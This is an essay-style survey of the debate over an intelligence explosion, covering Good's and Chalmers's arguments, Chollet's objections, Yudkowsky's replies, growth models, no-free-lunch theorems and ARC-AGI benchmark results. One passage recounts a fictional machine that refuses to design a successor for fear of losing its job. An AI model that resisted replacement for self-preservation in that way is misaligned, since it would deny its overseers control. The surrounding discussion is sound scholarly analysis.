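# Arguments against an intelligence explosion: situational intelligence, civilisation, and whether minds can design better minds

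## What an intelligence explosion is, and what its critics deny

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in machine intelligence, driven by machines that design better machines. None has yet occurred. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the standard argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In November 2017 François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay against it. The dispute that followed is partly about what intelligence is and partly about how fast anything can improve itself. The question is now a practical one because AI companies use their own systems in AI research. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an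 intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument

Good's argument takes up only a few sentences of a long paper on memory and meaning. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
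4. Those machines could design better ones in their turn, and so on.
5. Therefore machine intelligence would explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not write out step 4, but it is implicit in his text, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper. Step 3 also has a gap. The definition gives a machine that designs better than any human does, but the argument needs a machine that can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled this gap in *The Singularity*. If the machine is a better designer than any human, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the next machine.

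Good also answered two objections of his day. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good conceded that a machine of merely ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, which matters because it amounts to a guess that the human level is not hard to surpass. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

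He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in *Technological Singularity*.

### Chalmers's version and its key premise

Chalmers restated the argument as explicit premises that a critic can deny. He uses AI for machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's, AI+ for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ for intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after"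 means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", which allows for disasters, resource shortages, and people or machines deciding not to continue. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely of these.

The crucial step in Good's argument is the last premise, which goes from AI+ to AI++. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, then enough generations lead to AI++. This reasoning relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

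If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. In an example from Chalmers, however, a gain of 10 per cent yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, and the series never ends, yet the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. So step 4 of Good's argument can be true even if no explosion follows.

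Chalmers says the thesis might fail because intelligence may have an upper limit not far above ours, because returns may diminish, or because intelligence may correlate poorly with skill at design. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of these structural worries, but replies that a small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and cannot show that returns hold up over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

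Thorstad seems right about the evidence. Turing's case contains only one link of the chain, since the computers he designed did not design anything themselves. This does not make the thesis false, and Chalmers needs less than his word "always" suggests. It would be enough for proportionality to hold within one class of systems for a limited number of generations, say a hundred. He also does not need a single quantity called intelligence. A capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, is enough if other capacities people care about rise with it.

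### Four claims under one name

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's output improves the system or its successor, which then does the next round of improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term very broadly, including for cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. A seed AI is the hypothetical first system good enough at AI design to start such a process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, says in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that he coined that term in 1998. Recursive self-improvement doesn't require a seed AI. Engineers who use one AI model to help write the code for the next already have a weak form of it.

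People who argue about an intelligence explosion often run together four different claims:

1. A feedback loop exists, in which better AI helps to make better AI.
2. The loop speeds progress up, compared with the same research without it.
3. Growth keeps accelerating round after round and does not settle at a new steady rate.
4. Growth becomes extreme within months or years.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear reactor, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. In the reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. It was slow because a small share of the neutrons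 came late, from the further decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately by fission, had reached the same factor of 1.0006 alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A feedback loop of the same strength can thus run 1,200 times faster or slower, depending on its generation time, the time one full round takes.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three cases for AI by the return on reinvested intelligence. In a "fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing power, and life goes on much as before. In a "combustion", AI labour gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, perhaps until output doubles every few months. In an "explosion", a system immediately reinvests its gains in larger artificial brains, faster processing and better algorithms, which no human has been able to do with a brain. He argues for the explosion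 but treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

### The growth equation

A small equation separates the claims more exactly. Let *I* be the level of machine intelligence and *t* the time in years, and write

dI/dt = k·I^p

The left side is the speed at which *I* grows. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly the present level of intelligence feeds back into growth. With p = 0 there is no feedback at all, and growth is linear. With p = 1 the speed is proportional to the level, and growth is exponential. With p = 2 a doubling of intelligence quadruples the speed. In that case the solution is I = I₀/(1 − k·I₀·t), where I₀ is the starting level, and it goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(k·I₀). Starting from I₀ = 1 with k = 0.1 per year, the values are these:

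| Years | p = 0 (linear) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (infinite in finite time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

After one year the three levels are within about one per cent of each other, so people can hardly tell from a short record of progress which curve they are on.

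Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the number of units gained per year, from relative growth, the percentage gained per year. The exponential curve accelerates only in the absolute sense, because its percentage rate stays the same. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises too. Thorstad calculates that exponential growth takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years at one doubling every two years. In a model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

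Under other values of *k* and *p*, some of the four claims hold while others fail. With *p* = ½ and the same *k*, the level after ten years is 2.25, compared with 2.00 without feedback. The loop exists and speeds up progress, but the percentage growth rate falls throughout. With *p* = 2 and *k* = 0.001, both the absolute and percentage growth rates rise, but the first doubling still takes 500 years. An exponential that doubles every month, by contrast, grows 4,096-fold in a year at a constant percentage rate. Critics and advocates therefore cannot settle whether extreme growth will occur within a year by showing only whether *p* is greater than 1.

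People who use such models generally expect some limit to intervene before the curve reaches infinity, and claim only that it may fit well over a large range until then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a further restriction based on generation time, since real improvement arrives in rounds. If each round adds the square of the current level, the sequence from 1 runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but the level stays finite at every date as long as rounds cannot shrink below some minimum length. To reach infinity in finite time, the rounds must get shorter, and quickly. That happens in what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, which he distinguishes from an intelligence explosion because the machines get faster without getting cleverer. They design faster chips, which make them faster designers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the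 second one year and the third six months, the infinite series of doublings is over in four years.

The exponent also depends on how one measures *I*. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so claims that progress "is linear" or "is exponential" mean little without a stated scale.

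### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's essay appeared on Medium as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", and Mind Matters (2018) quoted it under that title a year later. It also circulates with one word changed, as in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. The change matters because a single coherent account of how an explosion could happen would refute a claim of impossibility, but not a claim of implausibility. The milder word also suits the evidence better, since one of Chollet's main premises is that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, which he called a purely empirical statement.

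His target is the story in which a seed AI slightly more capable than humans begins to design better AIs and shortly leaves human intelligence behind by orders of magnitude. He has seven main arguments against it, and they strike Good's argument in different places:

| Chollet's argument | What it attacks in Good's argument |
|---|---|
| No intelligence is general, because every problem-solver, the human brain included, specialises in certain problems. | The definition, on which one machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity |
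| Intelligence is situational: it exists only in a brain, body, environment and culture working together. | The assumption that a better-designed machine is, by itself, a more intelligent one |
| The environment, not the brain, now limits what people achieve, which is why exceptional intelligence does not bring proportionally exceptional power. | The inference from greater intelligence to greater feats of design |
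| Human intelligence is largely externalised, held in books, tools, institutions and other people, so that it takes a civilisation to build AI. | The premise that designing machines is an activity of a single mind, which one machine could take over |
| Not one of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself. | The claim that a mind can design a better mind |
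| Systems that improve themselves, science above all, already surround us, and their progress is linear or levels off. | The step from repeated improvement to an explosion |
| Bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions hold back any system that improves itself. | The assumption that each round leaves room for another of the same size |

Florent Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reprints part of Chollet's closing summary, which puts the situational argument first. Chollet accepts the feedback loop. He thinks civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a long time, and that AI will become one more of its tools. But he denies that better artificial brains would change the pace in any qualitative way, so he rejects both sustained acceleration and extreme growth. His arguments about friction and the record of science do not depend on his theory of intelligence,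 and could succeed even if intelligence were perfectly general and resided entirely in the machine.

Yudkowsky published a passage-by-passage reply to Chollet's essay in December 2017. He most often objects that an argument in the essay, if it worked, would also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. In a blog post the same month, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title, and argued, against Chollet, that scientific progress has been accelerating.

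Yudkowsky wrote that his MIRI reply was meant to test whether Chollet's particular arguments are valid, not to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Even if an explosion were impossible, a bad argument for that conclusion would still be bad. Someone could also answer all seven of Chollet's arguments without proving the proportionality thesis or establishing a value for the exponent *p*. Thorstad, for example, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, which is more than Chollet allows. He still rejects the explosion because he finds no good reason to expect the kind of growth it requires.

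## Whether general intelligence exists

Good's argument begins with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Chollet's first argument is that no mind, human or artificial, has a general ability of this kind. He relies on the no free lunch theorem, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his MIRI reply. The argument runs:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than chance.
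2. So a method that does well on some problems does badly on others, and every intelligence is specialised.
3. So "ever more general intelligence" has no meaning. A machine can only become better at some particular class of problems.

Chollet also argues that the minds we know are specialised. A Go program can only play Go, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human. If he is right, general intelligence does not exist as a quantity that could grow, so the idea of it exploding is meaningless rather than improbable.

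### The theorem on three points

David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem for search in 1997. It concerns algorithms that look up the values of an unknown function one point at a time and know nothing about the function except the values they have already found. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives a compact statement. Any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions, whatever the measure of performance, provided that they are deterministic and never look at the same point twice. In symbols, for algorithms A and B and any number of looks *m*,

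Σ P(A, f, m) = Σ P(B, f, m)

Each sum runs over every function *f* from the given points to the given values, and P is any score that depends only on the values found in the first *m* looks.

There are eight functions that assign yes or no to each of three points, a, b and c. Suppose the task is to find a yes. One searcher checks the points in the order a, b, c, and another checks them in reverse.

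| Values at a, b, c | Looks needed, starting from a | Looks needed, starting from c |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | never | never |
| no, no, yes | 3 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 3 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |

Both searchers succeed at the first look four times, at the second look twice and at the third look once, and both fail once. The same holds for every other searcher. Four of the eight functions have a yes at whatever point it looks at first, and four have a no. Because the list contains every combination, the four functions that match the first answer split two and two at whatever unseen point it looks at next, and the third look splits each remaining pair. So each of the eight possible sequences of answers comes up for exactly one function, even if the searcher uses its first answer to choose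 its second point. Any two searchers meet the same eight sequences, though on different functions, so any score based on the sequences has the same average for both.

The same is true of prediction. After someone has seen the values at a and b, two functions are still possible, one with a yes at c and one with a no. Any rule for guessing the value at c is therefore right for four of the eight functions.

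The tie disappears once the functions have some regularity. If a yes at one point guarantees a yes at all later points, only four functions remain: no-no-no, no-no-yes, no-yes-yes and yes-yes-yes. A searcher who starts at c finds a yes at the first look in three of the four cases, while one who starts at a does so in only one. The rule "c has the same value as b" is right in three cases, and the opposite rule in one.

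Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. The set of four regular functions is not closed, because it includes no-no-yes but not no-yes-no. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight functions are closed. The share becomes negligible with more points, and Igel and Toussaint add that the problem classes people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed.

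### Why the real world is different

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has almost no bearing on our world. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called it trivial that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and thought it a bad sign that Chollet inferred limits on AI from this. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* cites another computer scientist, Marcus Hutter, who had already called the theorem a myth with little practical importance, since people do not usually want to find the maximum of white noise.

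An average that gives all sequences equal weight is almost entirely an average over sequences with no usable pattern. A hundred coin flips can come out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, but there are fewer than 2⁵⁰ computer programs shorter than 50 bits. Each program produces at most one sequence, so programs that short can produce fewer than one in a quadrillion of the possible sequences. Someone who believed that all sequences were equally likely would still put the chance of another head at 50 per cent after a thousand heads in a row.

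Yudkowsky uses coin flips to give "more general" a meaning that does not require success at every possible problem. Laplace's rule of succession is a method for predicting the next flip of a coin that may be biased. It starts from the assumption that the coin's true frequency of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After M heads and N tails, one weights each θ by how well it fits the flips so far, θ^M·(1 − θ)^N, and takes the average. The result is

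probability of heads next = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Before any flips, this gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6 rather than zero. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 66.5 per cent, which is close to the observed two thirds.

One can compare this rule with a fixed guess by adding up the surprise, measured in bits, for each over the same 200 flips. An outcome adds one bit if its predicted probability was 1/2 and two bits if it was 1/4, so a lower total is better.

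| 200 flips | Always 50% heads | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 heads, 54 tails | 200 | 168 | 172 |
| 14 heads, 186 tails | 200 | 358 | 78 |
| 100 heads, 100 tails | 200 | 234 | 204 |
| heads-tails-tails, repeated | 200 | 282 | 188 |

The guess of 73 per cent does best, by a small margin, on the coin for which it is exactly right, but does very badly on the coin that gives 7 per cent heads. Laplace's rule does well on both. On the evenly balanced flips it does slightly worse than the constant guess of 50 per cent, so there is a trade-off, but the loss is only about four bits in 200.

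In the last row, a person beats all three methods. Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails, so it ends up giving heads a probability of about one third. A person soon notices that the sequence repeats every three flips and then predicts each flip with near certainty. Yudkowsky ranks a further method, Solomonoff induction, above the human. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. It can learn any pattern that a short program generates, including patterns no person would spot. But no ordinary computer can run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

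This gives an ordering from the fixed guess to Laplace's rule, to a human, to Solomonoff induction, in which each does well in a wider range of the environments that a regular universe tends to produce than the one before. Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal, and it does not show how far above the human level a machine that someone can build might get. But it does refute the inference from "no method is best at everything" to "no method is more general than another". He also observes that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. People did not evolve for the Moon, but what they learned on Earth about charges and falling bodies remains true there.

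Wolpert (2020), one of the theorem's discoverers, says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he never meant to recommend the assumption that all problems are equally likely. But he warns that rejecting this assumption is not enough to tell anyone which algorithm to use, because that depends on how the real distribution of problems is uneven. His example is cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learning methods on data held back from training and choosing the one that does best. Choosing the worst would succeed just as often over all possible worlds. Scientists who choose the best are therefore assuming something about this world, and Wolpert thinks the assumption is very hard to write down, although nobody disputes it. He says that attempts to refute the theorem with the preference for short programs that underlies Solomonoff induction also assume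 a particular distribution.

So Yudkowsky's reply depends on a fact about the universe that can't be derived from mathematics. This does not help Chollet much. Wolpert shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets, so intelligence is relative to a world. But people and machines live in the same world, and one can fit it better than the other. Chollet has since accepted the main point, writing in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the theorem averages over a uniform distribution of problems, but that the tasks relevant to our universe are not distributed this way.

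### Many kinds of intelligence and no single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his site The Technium. He thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but its mind is otherwise dim compared with ours. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly compares such a ranking to the old ladder of evolution, which biologists have given up because every living species descends from an equally long line of successful ancestors.

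He adds an argument from engineering that nobody can optimise a design in every respect at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He also doubts that any one dimension of intelligence extends without limit, and asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit. He expects a spread of new and alien kinds of mind, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion".

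*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton's technology-policy blog, CITP Blog, argues that intelligence may well have many dimensions, but that one mind can still be smarter than another. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them. Similarly, a machine that beat people in every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than them however the dimensions were weighted. One reader objected in a comment that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but not those of intelligence. That is a fair point about measurement, but a machine could still be ahead of people even if nobody had measured its lead.

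Chalmers pointed out that a single self-amplifying capacity can drive an explosion, so machines need not be superior in every dimension. Suppose a machine scores 5 at designing AI and 1 at negotiation, and a human scores 3 at both. Neither is smarter overall. If each machine's skill at designing AI produces more of that skill in the next machine, the design scores can still run 5, 8, 14 and so on while negotiation stays at 1. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can then create an even greater one.

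His engineering argument is true for a fixed budget. A computer of a given size has to divide its resources between memory and speed, but a larger computer can have more of both. If generalists turn out to be worse at AI research, developers can also build systems that specialise in it, and a specialist would be enough to keep the self-improvement loop going.

Kelly's point does count against Good's conclusion. A machine that is superb at designing machines but poor at most other things would not surpass people in all intellectual activities. Good's conclusion also requires Chalmers's condition that other abilities rise too, and only tests of real systems can establish that.

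In 2017 Kelly also looked for evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially, and found none. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability required an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so exponential effort adds levels only one at a time. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion. The objection is serious, but it concerns the returns to effort and would apply just as well if intelligence had only one dimension.

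### Chollet's definition of 2019

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet replaced the claim that there is no general intelligence with a more precise one that separates intelligence from skill. A person who plays chess well must be intelligent, because they had to learn the game with an ability they could have used to learn other things. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. Developers can reach any level of skill by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

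Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks. The definition takes account of three other things:

- Priors are what the system knows or assumes before it starts on the task.
- Experience is the practice it gets.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test depart from those in practice.

If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for similar amounts of time, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed.

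Chollet still holds that human intelligence is specialised, but now supports this with evidence about humans. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one, where one of the simplest known rules of thumb outperforms them. They solve puzzles easily in two dimensions, with difficulty in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim, climb mountains and do many things the body did not evolve to do, but would not survive long on Venus. He thinks generality is a matter of degree within a scope of tasks, and that a universal intelligence, good at everything, is not a sound goal.

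This definition allows intelligence to be compared and raised. Chollet sees no prior reason to think human efficiency is an upper limit, and writes that people may build systems that generalise better than humans or over a wider scope, and that these would be more intelligent than us. This undermines most of his first argument against the explosion. A supporter of Good can choose AI research as the scope and ask whether machines might learn new tasks in it more efficiently than people do. The definition does not settle whether more efficient learners would also design better learners, so the proportionality thesis remains open.

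In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker likes the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The other agrees that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad, ordinary notion reduces to it. Skill matters at least as much for the loop in which AI improves AI, because a company that wants better AI gains from a system that is already excellent at AI research, even if that system learned inefficiently.

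### How AI systems have done on Chollet's tests

Chollet's paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize, which runs competitions on this test and its successors. According to ARC Prize, the best competition entries scored 30 per cent on private puzzles in 2023 and 53 per cent in 2024.

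ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version in the same format. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24.03 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in the December 2026 results, four teams passed 85 per cent and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system used open-source AI and had no internet access, so it could not send the puzzles to a company's larger model.

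ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what information the model keeps between moves.

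| System | When reported | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), maximum reasoning | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs, competition winner | December 2026 | Competition entry | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December 2026 | Provider Adapter | 100% |

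With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI had complained about this difference in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move, and it lost access to its oldest moves when the record grew too long. It scored 13.3 per cent on the public games under these conditions, and 38.3 per cent once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

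Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly criticised this comparison, since the two figures come from different harnesses. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain in about two months. It is less clear which harness tests intelligence more fairly. The Standard harness treats all models alike, but it makes them lose their train of thought after every move, which human players do not. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2 per cent in one harness and 96.7 per cent in the other. This gap supports another of Chollet's claims, that what a mind can do depends on what surrounds it.

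The number of moves bears more directly on Chollet's definition than the score does, because it measures how much experience a player needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared Astra's moves on each level with the median for people who completed it, drawn from a group of about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

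These results still do not show that Astra is more intelligent than people in Chollet's sense. The move count starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, and no one outside OpenAI can easily check how much of Astra's training helps with games like these. The test is also narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

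Even with these reservations, the record is hard to reconcile with the view that "more general" means nothing. Three times Chollet and his colleagues made a test of unfamiliar tasks that people could do and AI systems mostly could not, and each time the systems largely caught up, most recently within months. None of the three tests measures whether a system can build a better AI system, which is the ability Good's argument depends on. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement in its next generation of benchmarks.

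## Whether intelligence depends on its situation

Chollet's second argument is that intelligence is situational and exists only in a brain, body, environment and culture working together. His new definition of intelligence does not affect this argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he said that people who expect an explosion treat intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, which gives orders to a body that acts on an environment. He thinks these parts depend on each other too closely to be separated in this way. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he writes that nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by tuning its brain, just as nobody can raise a factory line's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. A seed AI that rewrote its own code would improve only one of the four parts, and the other three would soon limit its gains.

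This view combines two claims. The development claim is that a mind needs a body, surroundings and an upbringing to become intelligent at all. A child who grows up without language is evidence about this claim. The opportunity claim is that a developed mind needs the right circumstances to achieve anything. A brilliant adult who spends forty years in a dull job is evidence about that one. One requirement might be easy for machines to meet and the other hard.

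Yudkowsky does not dispute that minds need an environment. He replies that neither he, Nick Bostrom, nor any other major technical writer he knows of has claimed that minds can solve problems independently of one. So the disagreement is about how much experience a mind needs, how long it takes to get that experience, and how far circumstances limit what a better mind can do.

### A human brain in an octopus's body

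Chollet asks what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He concedes that nobody can do the experiment, but he expects the brain to fail to control the body and the animal to die soon. Human babies have reflexes and ways of learning that depend on hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes that can follow an object while the head moves, so a human brain would be badly prepared for eight arms. The example also suits the octopus because about two thirds of its neurons are in its arms.

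Yudkowsky answers that the result depends on whether the brain's expectations are fixed or only a starting point. He illustrates this with the coin-flip predictors from his reply to the no free lunch argument. The part of the brain that controls movement could be like the rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which can never adapt to a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. Or it could be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73 per cent but learns from new flips. He suggests this rule would get to 7 per cent after another thousand flips, which is a little optimistic. After a thousand flips with 70 heads, it gives (72 + 70 + 1)/(98 + 1,000 + 2), or 13 per cent, and it takes about 6,500 flips to get below 8. A strong wrong expectation therefore delays learning without preventing it, though an animal could starve before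 it adapts.

The thought experiment tests how well a newborn controls its limbs, so it is hard to see what it implies for a machine that designs machines. Adults can drive cars and fly aeroplanes, neither of which existed when human brains evolved, and Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot. They could also write a learning program to control the arms, which he considers the closest parallel to what a seed AI would do.

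Experiments on real octopuses do not settle whether intelligence depends on its situation either. The blogger aqsalose points out in *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that it is difficult to get an octopus to work on problems that don't interest it. This could mean that octopus intelligence is limited or, as Chollet thinks, that all intelligence is tied to a way of life.

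### A gifted person 10,000 years ago

Chollet's historical example is stronger. He imagines a person of high potential born 10,000 years ago, who probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read or write, and met few intellectual challenges. That person's brain was much like ours, but no one then could have designed a computer. The environment must therefore explain most of the difference between what people achieved then and what they achieve now.

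Chollet also infers from this that the environment is still the bottleneck today, and that nothing indicates our opportunities have outgrown our brains. This does not follow. Let *b* be the capacity of a person's brain and *e* what the environment offers. Achievement might be the product, *b* × *e*, or the smaller of the two. Suppose that *b* is 1,000 and that *e* has risen from 1 to 100 since the Stone Age.

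| | Product of *b* and *e* | Smaller of *b* and *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age (b = 1,000, e = 1) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Today (b = 1,000, e = 100) | 100,000 | 100 |
| Today, with a brain twice as good (b = 2,000, e = 100) | 200,000 | 100 |

Both rules fit the history, because both give a hundredfold rise in achievement with no change in the brain. They differ in the last row, where a better brain doubles achievement under one rule and adds nothing under the other, which is the rule Chollet's argument requires. Human brains changed too little over ten thousand years of history for that record to show which rule is right. We can find out by comparing people of different ability in similar surroundings, as studies of gifted children do.

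Yudkowsky also objects that today's environment must contain opportunities nobody has taken yet, because almost everyone expects technology to be more advanced in a hundred years. Even if people can only take these opportunities in order, because each invention makes the next one possible, a more powerful mind might go through the sequence faster and create its own opportunities as it goes.

### Children who grew up without other people

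According to Chollet, children who grow up in the wild from their earliest years effectively become animals and cannot acquire human behaviour or language when they return. He admits the evidence is scarce. The two best-known cases are Victor of Aveyron and Genie.

Victor came out of the woods in southern France in 1800, when he was about twelve. The physician Jean Itard worked with him in Paris for about five years. Victor learned to dress himself, lay a table, understand many spoken requests and recognise written words, and he became attached to the housekeeper who looked after him. He never learned to speak beyond a few sounds and words. The father of a girl known by the pseudonym Genie kept her shut in a room in California from before the age of two until 1970, when she was thirteen, and beat her when she made a noise. After her release she learned many words and could combine them to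 say what she wanted, but her grammar remained far from normal.

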